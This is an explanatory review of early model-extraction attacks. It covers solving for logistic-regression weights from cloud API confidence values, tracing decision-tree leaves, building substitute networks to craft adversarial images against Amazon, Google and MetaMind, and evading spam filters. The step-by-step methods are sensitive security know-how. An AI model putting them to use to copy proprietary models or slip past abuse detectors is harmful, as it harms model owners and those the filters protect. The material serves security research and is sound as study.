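# Early imitation attacks on image classifiers and language-processing models

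## How a model can be copied through its query interface

An imitation attack copies a machine-learning model without access to its inner workings. The attacker sends inputs to the model through the interface its owner provides to users, records the answers, and trains a second model to give the same answers. Researchers also call this model extraction or model stealing. The model under attack is the target model ("victim" in most papers). The attacker's model is the copy, which papers also call a substitute, a knockoff, a student or an imitation model.

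For this purpose, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a row of figures from a medical record, and returns an answer. The answer depends on the model's parameters, a list of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted by working through many example inputs. The simplest models have a few dozen parameters, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Most of the early attacks targeted classifiers, models that pick one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers that propose ways of copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which concerned image classifiers.

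Copying became a commercial worry once companies began to sell predictions by the query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) surveyed cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The services trained models on data that customers uploaded, and Google and BigML let customers charge other people to use their models. Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while 1,000 queries on BigML cost between $0.10 and $5, depending on the subscription.

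Selling a model's answers works as a business only if buyers keep coming back, because the owner spends most of the money before selling anything. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 per training run, and adds that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training. A buyer who can build a working model from a batch of purchased answers avoids these costs.

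### The four steps

The procedure has hardly changed over the years. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describe it in nearly the same terms for very different targets.

1. Collect inputs. The attacker needs things to send: photographs, sentences, rows of numbers. The best case is data from the same source as the target's own training data. Failing that, the attacker can use data from the same subject area, or unrelated data, or inputs that a program has made up.
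2. Query the target model with each input.
3. Store each input together with the answer. The stored pairs form the transfer set, which plays the part that a hand-labelled training set plays in ordinary machine learning. The target model has done the labelling.
4. Train the copy on the transfer set.

Training means choosing the copy's parameters so that its outputs come as close as possible to the stored answers. Write V(x) for the target's answer to input x, C(x; θ) for the copy's answer when its parameters are θ, and L for a loss, a number that grows as the two answers move apart. With m pairs in the transfer set, the attacker looks for the θ that minimises the average loss:

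(1/m) · [ L(C(x₁; θ), V(x₁)) + … + L(C(xₘ; θ), V(xₘ)) ]

The usual method is gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a handful of pairs.

For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the target gives class k the probability vₖ and the copy gives it cₖ, the loss on that input is −Σ vₖ log cₖ. Suppose the target gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for lorry, and the half-trained copy gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.89. Its minimum is about 0.80, which it reaches exactly when the copy's probabilities equal the target's.

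However, the average covers only inputs that the attacker has sent, and the copy is meant to be used on others. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Privacy*, treat this as an ordinary function approximation problem, in which one can approximate a function well under mild conditions, given enough query-response pairs. Getting enough pairs is difficult because each one requires a query, and much later research looked for ways to choose inputs so that fewer were needed.

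### What the attacker sees, spends and starts with

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The parameters, training data and architecture (the type of model and the arrangement of its parts) stay hidden. With white-box access, a user can download the model and inspect it. In 2016, Amazon and Google offered only black-box access. In published experiments, the attacker often has more information than black-box access would provide. Li and colleagues class several well-known attacks on image classifiers as "grey-box" because the attacker needed some knowledge of the training data's distribution or the target's architecture.

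How much an attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. A hard label gives only the most likely class. A soft label gives a probability for every class. Tramèr and colleagues call these probabilities confidence values, and they found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned them to high precision. In the example above, a hard label would have been "cat", without the probability the target gave to "fox". Training on that label would have pushed the copy towards complete certainty, which the target did not have.

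Those small probabilities carry a lot of information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the classic account in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which was about compressing their own large models rather than attacking someone else's. They point out that a classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the ratio shows how the model groups things. In their test on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the plain way, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of soft labels, because the plain network had no protection against overfitting. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small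 network to match the large one. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers raised a single parameter that had made it predict "3" too rarely. They chose the new value using test results, so the second figure is a best case, but even the first suggests that an attacker's inputs need not cover everything the target can recognise.

If an image of a handwritten 2 is given a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, neither number has much effect on the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with a "temperature" T before training, which amounts to raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. At T = 20, the value they used for the digits, the 3 ends up with about half the weight of the 2, and the 7 with about a third. An attacker can do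 the same arithmetic on the answers of a prediction service if it returns enough decimal places, but rounding to two places would turn both small probabilities into zero.

The query budget is the maximum number of inputs that the attacker can send. In the image-classifier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, budgets run from under 10,000 queries to more than a million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 10,000 queries would have cost $5 and a million $500, so the price would not have stopped many people. Oliynyk and colleagues warn against treating a budget as the number of queries an attack needs, because it is only the limit that the experimenters set, and the copy may have stopped improving well before reaching it. The number needed also depends on how hard the target's task is, so 10,000 queries may be plenty to copy a model that tells ten digits apart but far too few for one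 that identifies a thousand species of bird.

Attackers usually start from a pretrained model, which somebody has already trained on a large body of general data. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further for a particular task. The attacker then needs queries only to learn what is special about the target. For image classifiers, the common starting point is a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues consider pretraining a real advantage, greatest where the pretraining data resemble the target's, and complain that papers often do not report whether the copy was pretrained. Two attacks with the same query budget and the same score may therefore differ a good deal in how much they took from the target.

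Some attackers copy a model only to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Most methods for finding such changes require white-box access, which the attacker has to the copy. Many inputs that fool one model also fool another that does a similar job, a tendency researchers call transfer. Reported transfer rates are hard to compare because larger changes fool more models. In the twelve papers for which Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings, the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

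### Distillation and attack

Hinton and colleagues named their compression method distillation. A large "teacher" model labels a transfer set, and a smaller "student" model learns from the labels. Step four of an imitation attack works the same way, with the same objective and often the same loss.

One possible difference between distillation and extraction is how much the person copying the model knows. A developer distilling a model normally has white-box access to the teacher and holds the original training data, while an attacker has neither. *CaBaGe* (2024), a paper on copying without real data, makes this distinction and adds that distillation is mostly about getting a small model, while extraction is about using few queries. The difference in knowledge is not strict, however. Hinton and colleagues already allowed for a transfer set entirely of unlabelled data, and *Data-Free Model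 Extraction* (2020) notes that even a model's owner may lack the original training set, for instance because it is too large or confidential. Researchers also disagree about which of the two contains the other, though the choice makes little mathematical difference. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) presents distillation as a special case of extraction in which the person copying the model knows more, while Xian and colleagues treat extraction with plenty of inside knowledge as a case of distillation.

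Consent does separate distillation from extraction. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, distinguish the two by intent and legitimacy. Authorised people distil models for efficiency, whereas extraction reproduces someone else's property without permission. They add that many AI providers forbid distillation in their terms of service. Everyday usage has since blurred the words again. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, but also accuses three rival laboratories of using it illicitly on its Claude models. By October of that year, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic was using "distillation attacks" as the standard name for covert, large-scale copying of one model's capabilities into another.

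### Accuracy and agreement

There are two ways to ask how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the true answer. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. For N test inputs with true answers y:

accuracy = (number of inputs where C(x) = y) / N

agreement = (number of inputs where C(x) = V(x)) / N

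A copy can be as accurate as its target without giving the same answers. Suppose the target and the copy are each right on 90 of 100 inputs. If they give the same wrong answers on the same ten inputs, they agree on all 100. If they fail on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 20 and agree on only 80. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has reproduced this particular model rather than built another decent one. High agreement also leaves the copy's accuracy uncertain. A copy that agrees with this target on 95 inputs may be right on anywhere from 85 to 95 of the 100.

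The aims of agreement and accuracy conflict wherever the target makes mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues write that a copy built for agreement should reproduce the target's errors, while one built for accuracy should correct them. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier noted in a footnote that a copy can predict the true answers better than the target does and still be a poor match for it.

Agreement between a copy and its target also depends on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured it once on held-out data resembling the training set and once on points drawn uniformly at random from all inputs the model accepts. For an image classifier, nearly all of these random points are visual noise. A copy may match its target on photographs but disagree with it on noise, which hardly matters to someone who wants to sort photographs.

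### Three motives

Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues set out three motives, and the first is to avoid query charges. A user buys enough answers to train a copy and then gets predictions free. This saves money only if the copy costs less than the predictions the user would otherwise have bought, so it suits heavy users. If a cloud service charges little for training and expects to recover the cost from later queries, a customer can also have it train a model on a large dataset, copy the model and leave the service with the unrecovered cost. These attackers need an accurate copy, and one that corrects the target's mistakes is even better. Later, Kiribuchi and colleagues mentioned resale on black markets as another gain, and Li and colleagues pointed out that a company with a local copy no longer has to send its private code to an outside provider.

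The second motive is to learn about the training data. A model trained on medical records or photographs of faces can leak information about the people in them, and many known techniques for extracting that information work better with white-box access. An attacker who lacks such access to the target can use the copy instead. For this purpose, it matters more that the copy matches the target, down to the exact probabilities, because the information leaks through the target's behavior, including its mistakes.

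A third reason to copy a model is to evade it. Some models are built to detect abuse, such as spam filters, malware classifiers and network intrusion detectors. A spammer who tests messages on the real filter uses up queries and risks drawing attention. With a copy, the spammer can test thousands of wordings in private and send only one that gets through. For this to work, the copy has to make the same mistakes as the filter, even if it isn't good at recognising spam in general.

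## Spam filters and cloud prediction services, 2005 to 2016: solving for a model's parameters

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how much a spammer can learn about a filter by testing messages on it. Spammers were already padding junk mail with words and paragraphs typical of legitimate mail. Earlier research had worked out the spammer's best strategy by assuming that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought was rarely true. Their spammer instead sends messages to a test account behind the filter and learns only whether each one arrives.

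Many spam filters were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add up the results and flag the input if the total passes a threshold. With two features, the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs is a straight line, and with more features it is a flat surface. Lowd and Meek showed how to find this boundary starting from one flagged and one unflagged input, when the features can take any numerical value.

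1. Start from the flagged input and change its features, one at a time, to the values in the unflagged one. At some point the answer flips. The feature that changed last must have a weight other than zero.
2. Set that weight to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the flip. The attacker is free to choose the size, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes none of the answers.
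3. Halve the interval around the flip again and again until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary. Then move the same feature one unit further, so that the total is one unit short of the threshold.
4. Move each of the other features in turn until the answer flips back. If half a unit of a feature makes up the missing unit, its weight is 2.

For example, a classifier might flag an input when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The attacker knows that it flags (1, 0) and passes (0, 1). Changing x₁ to 0 in the flagged input leaves the answer the same, but then changing x₂ to 1 flips it, so the attacker assigns x₂ a weight of −1. A halving search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) finds the boundary at (0, 0.5). The attacker then starts from (0, 1.5), one unit beyond the boundary, and raises x₁ until the answer flips at 0.5, which means x₁ has a weight of 2. With both weights known, the attacker uses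 the boundary point to calculate the constant, 0.5. High precision takes few extra queries, since ten more halvings narrow an interval about a thousandfold.

Real spam filters mostly check only whether each word is present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The spammer does not need to know this, because they only want to get a message through with as few altered words as possible. They can start from a legitimate message and edit it towards the intended spam, undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still lets the result through. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of altered words.

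Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. In more than half of the successful runs, the message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and in the worst run it needed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, and one run took nearly 6.5 million. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs on one filter and 27.6% on the other in which the attack could not start, because swapping words between the two starting messages never changed the filter's answer. A spammer could send 9,000 test emails but probably not six million. However, Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that using knowledge of email would greatly reduce the number of queries.

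### Confidence values turn queries into equations

The cloud services of 2016 gave away much more than a yes or no. Tramèr and colleagues began with logistic regression, a standard method in medicine and the social sciences that every service they reviewed offered. It computes the same weighted sum as a linear spam filter, then converts it into a probability p with a function called the sigmoid:

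p = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the input, with d features, w is the list of d weights and β is a constant, the bias. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It never gives the same result for two different numbers, so anyone can run it backwards:

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker chose x and received p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided that no equation follows from the others.

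The classifier from the spam example has w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. If a service offers it as a logistic regression and returns three decimal places, an attacker needs three queries:

- (0, 0) returns 0.622. The inverted sigmoid gives ln(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.498, which is β.
- (1, 0) returns 0.924, which inverts to 2.498. Subtracting β leaves w₁ = 2.000.
- (0, 1) returns 0.378, which inverts to −0.498. Subtracting β leaves w₂ = −0.996.

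The small errors come from rounding, so an early idea for a defence was to round more coarsely. Amazon returned 16 significant digits. The attacker also learns the true size of the weights, which can't be worked out from yes-or-no answers, and can send all the queries in one batch because none depends on an earlier answer.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted a logistic regression from each of their two-class datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the target on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than a billionth. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries, and therefore the cost, does not depend on the size of the training set.

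### More classes and a hidden layer

A logistic regression with c classes has a separate set of weights for each class, which makes c(d + 1) unknowns. In the usual version, called softmax, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ·x + βᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ·x + βⱼ)

Each answer now yields c equations, but every equation contains all the unknowns. No formula solves the system, so the attacker minimises a loss, as in ordinary training. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has only one minimum, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse one. One target model predicted race from census records and had five classes and 530 unknowns. A copy made with 265 queries agreed with it on 99.96% of held-out records, and 530 queries gave full agreement.

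The same procedure works on a small neural network. Tramèr and colleagues trained one on the census data with a hidden layer of 20 nodes. Each node computes its own weighted sum, applies a nonlinear function to it, and passes the result to a softmax. The network has 2,225 unknown parameters.

| Queries | Queries per unknown | Agreement on held-out records | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
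| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The loss for a network with a hidden layer can have several low points, and the search may settle in one that does not match the target. Here, extra equations solved this problem, and no run took longer than 200 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Solving the equations also exposed training data in one less common type of model, kernel logistic regression. This type of model compares each new input with stored training examples, so the examples are among the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns to recover recognisable versions of the 20 images of handwritten digits stored in one model. They then attacked a model that stored all 1,257 of its training images. This time they solved for only ten images, and the results looked like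 the average image of each digit. No cloud service offered this type of model at the time.

### Following the branches of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees, the only type of model BigML offered at first. A decision tree runs an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above a certain figure, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class and a confidence value. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer, so the output changes in jumps, and the confidence value depends on how the training data were distributed among the leaves rather than on a formula.

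Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify which leaf of a decision tree a query had reached. BigML reported the value to five decimal places, which was enough to tell every leaf apart in some trees, but in others many leaves shared a value. In the researchers' example, a tree sorts objects by colour and by size, from 0 to 100. The attacker queries a red object of size 50 and notes the confidence value. Red objects of sizes 0 and 100 return two different values, so the tree must split on size, and a binary search finds the splits at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries the other colours at size 50 and learns that the first leaf holds red objects between 40 and 60. Each new value marks another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until no new values appear.

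A faster version of the attack worked because BigML accepted incomplete inputs. If a query left out the feature needed for a test in the tree, BigML stopped at that test and returned the values stored there. The attacker started with an empty query, found out which feature the first test used, and worked down the tree layer by layer.

Among eight trees that BigML's users had published, with 26 to 318 leaves, both versions of the attack perfectly copied those in which each leaf had its own tag. The largest tree, which predicted a US state from tax records, took 101,057 queries to copy with the basic method and 29,609 with incomplete inputs. Shared tags hurt the basic method more. A tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 tags. The basic copy agreed with it on 92.45% of held-out records, while the copy built with incomplete inputs agreed on all of them.

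### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the live services. They trained all the target models in their own accounts, bypassed no access controls, and told the companies about the results in February 2016. In one BigML test, they set up a credit-risk decision tree as a black-box model and copied it from a second account. The experiments showed that the interfaces revealed enough information to copy a model, but they are not evidence that anyone had stolen a customer's model.

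| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census income | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s |

All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. Copying the census model cost $0.15 at Amazon's rates, and waiting for answers took up most of the time.

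Amazon's service took more investigation because it transformed the inputs before passing them to the model and documented this only in part. By default, it divided each numerical feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and recording where the output jumped. Because each bin held an equal share of the training records, the edges also revealed how the private data was distributed. Missing features helped again, because Amazon set them to zero, so a query with a single feature filled in gave an equation that was easy to solve. Where a transformation was undocumented, the researchers guessed what it was, extracted a model based on that guess and checked whether it matched.

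### Copying from class labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues found that if a service stops returning confidence values, copying its model takes more queries but is still possible. On two-class logistic regression, Lowd and Meek's boundary search worked without those values, but it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

They also trained copies on the target's labels in the ordinary way, using different methods to choose the inputs. The best method for linear models trained a rough copy on random inputs, then repeatedly queried the target on the inputs the copy was least certain about and retrained the copy. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. Models with more than two classes took 26,000 queries on average to pass 99.9% agreement, a hundred times as many as equation solving. Those queries would still have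 cost only $13 at Google's minimum price.

Neural networks were harder to copy. With an average of 108,200 queries per model, the copies reached 99.16% agreement with the originals on held-out data, and choosing inputs strategically worked little better than choosing them at random. That many queries would have cost about $54, so someone who only wanted free predictions would need more than 108,200 of them before the copy saved any money. For someone trying to evade an intrusion detector, the copy might still be worth the money.

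### Linear and tabular models in the age of explanations

Banks still use linear models despite the rise of neural networks, partly because regulators expect lenders to be able to explain their decisions, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. These explanations can also help an attacker. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells an applicant the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

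Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual can reveal a linear classifier's whole boundary. The shortest line from a point to the flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so it runs parallel to the classifier's weights. In the running example, the nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is (−0.2, 0.1). The step between them is a multiple of (2, −1), which gives the weights up to scale, and substituting the boundary point then gives the constant. The proof requires a smooth measure of distance, such as ordinary straight-line distance. If the service measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual may alter only one feature, and the attacker may need as many queries as there are features, plus one. Both results assume that the service returns the exact nearest point and that every feature can take any value, unlike the yes-or-no boxes on a loan form.

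Counterfactuals also remove the need for name tags on trees, which Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, regard as a strong assumption in the earlier attack. In their method, the attacker requests the nearest counterfactual to the centre of a region. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the answer is (0.5, 0.4), the tree has a split at 0.4 on the second feature, and the attacker divides the region there. A region with no counterfactual inside it needs no further division. This provably produces an exact copy, and it also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that such combinations would be harder to copy, though they had only considered ordinary predictions. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, the counterfactual method often needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than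 path-finding. But the attacker must be able to restrict the counterfactual to a chosen region, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, doubt that many real services allow this.

Magara and colleagues also question whether some common explanations tell an attacker anything they could not work out alone. They tested the parts of an existing attack that used two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, on five types of model and six datasets. Choosing features at random worked about as well on average as following the explanation's ranking of important features. LIME's cut points for numerical features raised agreement by up to 41 percentage points, but by default they are quartiles of the background data. In most tests, an attacker with a small sample of similar data could compute cut points that worked equally well.

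Their own attack uses no explanations. With 1,000 queries, it reached 91.6% agreement with a logistic regression that chose among 17 crops using seven features, and 49.6% with a decision tree for handwritten digits. The first figure probably understates the risk. The regression has 17 × 8 = 136 unknowns, so by Tramèr and colleagues' count, about 136 queries with precise probabilities should recover it completely. Their own attack also receives probabilities, but it trains its copy on class labels. This method works on several types of model, but it does not take advantage of their equations.

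An attacker may have no sample data. Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026), in *TabKD*, train a generator to make up records that cover every pair of feature ranges evenly, on the grounds that tabular models respond to combinations of features, such as high debt with low income. Compared with five other methods, their copies had the highest agreement with the original model in 14 of 16 pairings of dataset and model type. They also write that equation solving needs exponentially many queries when inputs have many features, but in the 2016 results for logistic models, the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

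### Faces, and the limits of equation solving

The largest model that Tramèr and colleagues solved for was a softmax classifier that recognised 40 people from photographs of 92 by 112 pixels. They wanted to know whether copying a model first would make it easier to reconstruct the faces in its training data. An earlier attack reconstructed each face by searching for the image that the classifier rated most likely to show a particular person. Through a query interface, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then ran the search on the copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model, and all 40 together took about a twentieth as many queries.

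Copying the model first helps only if the attacker wants many faces. For one face, the direct attack needs half as many queries. It also takes 24 minutes, while solving the equations took ten hours, so the copy saves time only after about 25 faces.

Solving for a model with 412,160 unknowns and no hidden layer took ten hours. Large image networks have millions of parameters in many layers, which makes equation solving harder for several reasons, including the number of queries. At five queries per parameter, the rate that produced a near-perfect copy of the census network, a network with ten million parameters would take 50 million queries, or $25,000 at Google's 2016 minimum price. That estimate may be too high, since a model with more classes returns more numbers per query, and the face model needed only one query for every ten unknowns.

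Spending more money is less help in finding the model's parameters. For a softmax model without hidden layers, the loss that the attacker minimizes has one lowest point. With hidden layers, this is no longer guaranteed, and a copy can fit the recorded answers closely but behave differently on other inputs. Researchers later recovered some small networks exactly, but their method relied on the geometry of one particular kind of node.

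To write down the equations, the attacker also has to know the target's architecture. Tramèr and colleagues tested a wrong guess by copying the census softmax, which has 530 unknowns, with a network of 1,000 hidden nodes and ten times as many queries. Agreement fell from 100% to 99.5%, and the error in the probabilities rose from less than one in ten million to about one in a hundred. The attack failed to recover the parameters, but 99.5% agreement is plenty for an attacker who only needs a model that behaves much like the target. Such an attacker does not need to know the architecture.

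## Substitute models for fooling image classifiers, 2016 to 2017

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) copied image classifiers to make adversarial examples for them. Earlier methods required either the target's parameters or a large labelled dataset for training a substitute, or copy, of the target. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker with neither, who could only send images to the target and see the class it rated most likely. This attacker trains a substitute, makes examples that fool it, and relies on transfer for those examples to fool the target too.

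### Growing a training set from a hundred images

An attacker without a dataset has to make up most of the images to send to the target. Papernot and colleagues first tried random noise, but substitutes trained on the target's answers did not learn the task, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target normally receives. They then developed a method that starts from a few real images.

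1. Collect a small seed set that covers every class, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. For images, this is usually a convolutional network, whose early layers look for small patterns anywhere in the picture.
3. Ask the target for the label of every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new ones, and go back to step 3.

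Step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of numbers with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the substitute's output for that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label V(x) that the target gave to image x, and keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + λ · sign(J(x)[V(x)])

The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 if brightening it would raise the substitute's output for the label, and to 0.3 if brightening it would lower it. When steps are this small, no other change of up to 0.1 per pixel affects the output much more. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the attacker needs the most answers where the output changes fastest.

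As written, the formula makes the substitute more certain of the label. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper mainly about detecting such attacks, instead describes the step using the gradient of the loss, which has the opposite sign and moves the image towards another class. Papernot and colleagues got better copies by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. In their longest runs, this raised a substitute's agreement with a neural network from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suspected that steps in a single direction soon pushed pixels past black or white, where the program had to cut them off.

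The number of images doubles every round. The attacker already has labels for the old images, so starting with n seeds and running ρ rounds requires n · 2^ρ queries in total. With 100 seeds, the total is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first σ rounds and then added only κ images per round, made from randomly chosen members of the set. The total becomes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds took 3,600 queries, and agreement fell from 89.28% to 82.90%.

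### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

To turn an ordinary image into an adversarial example, Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L gives, for each pixel, how fast the substitute's loss on the correct label y rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attack changes every pixel's brightness by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The main results use ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. The paper describes this as small enough for people to still recognise the digits.

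Papernot and colleagues attacked models trained through MetaMind, Amazon and Google services that automatically train a model on data a customer uploads. As the customer, they uploaded MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The companies kept the models private but let the researchers query them. MetaMind took 36 hours to train a neural network that was 94.97% accurate, while the Amazon and Google models reached about 92%. The researchers told the companies about the attacks.

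To attack MetaMind's model, the researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds took 6,400 queries starting from the 100 drawn digits and, at the same ratio, 9,600 starting from the 150 test images. The first substitute was 81.20% accurate on MNIST test images and the second 67.00%. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first and 78.72% of those made with the second.

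Papernot and colleagues trained both neural networks and logistic regressions as substitutes for the Amazon and Google models, each from 100 MNIST test images. Amazon also returned probabilities, but the team used only the labels. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
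|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (slower growth, alternating steps) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These rates depend heavily on ε. In one test against a model on the researchers' own machine, 22.35% of examples fooled the target at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The attacker also had little control over which wrong label the model gave. As ε grew, MetaMind's model labelled most altered digits 4 or 8, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) also notes that forcing a particular wrong class is harder with black-box access. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) demonstrated adversarial examples that produced a chosen wrong class on Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made image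 recognition service.

### Why a mediocre copy was enough

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component of the substitute's gradient, so an inaccurate copy can still show the attacker which way to change an input. The linear classifier from the previous section flags an input when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. A poor copy might flag it when x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 is above zero. Only the copy flags (0, 0.6). But both models have a positive weight on x₁ and a negative weight on x₂, so an attacker using either one to get the flagged input (0.2, 0.5) through will lower x₁ and raise x₂. Changing each by 0.3 gives (−0.1, 0.8), which neither model flags.

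Papernot and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by comparing the gradient signs of the substitute and target models on the MNIST test images. Signs chosen at random would match about half the time. The models' signs matched more often in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and they matched more often as the substitute went through more rounds. Substitutes that were worse at fooling the target had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched. The researchers offer this as an intuition and leave a formal treatment to later work.

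They also concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with its ability to fool the target. They based this on a test with photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign and a target they had trained themselves. Two substitutes whose training sets started with 1,000 images were 71.42% accurate, and a third, which started with 500, was 60.12% accurate. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of their adversarial examples fooled the target, and the least accurate substitute did at least as well as the others.

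That comparison covers only three substitutes, and the paper's results on digits suggest the opposite. Papernot and colleagues attacked one digit classifier using nine substitutes with different architectures. The substitutes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%, and they fooled the target 43% to 76% of the time. More accurate substitutes tended to fool the target more often, with a correlation of about 0.88. The three without convolutional layers were the least accurate and fooled the target least often, so architecture may account for much of the pattern. The paper describes the effect of architecture as limited, but Juuti and colleagues later tested 20 pairings in which the substitute and target had different architectures, and 19 of them did worse than a substitute with the target's architecture.

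Attacking through a substitute could even work better than attacking the target directly. Some defences against adversarial examples flatten the model's output around each training image, so that its gradient no longer shows an attacker how to alter the image. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking, and the attacker's substitute does not have it. They tested defensive distillation, which retrains a network using the high temperatures of knowledge distillation. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the defended network, but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature they tried.

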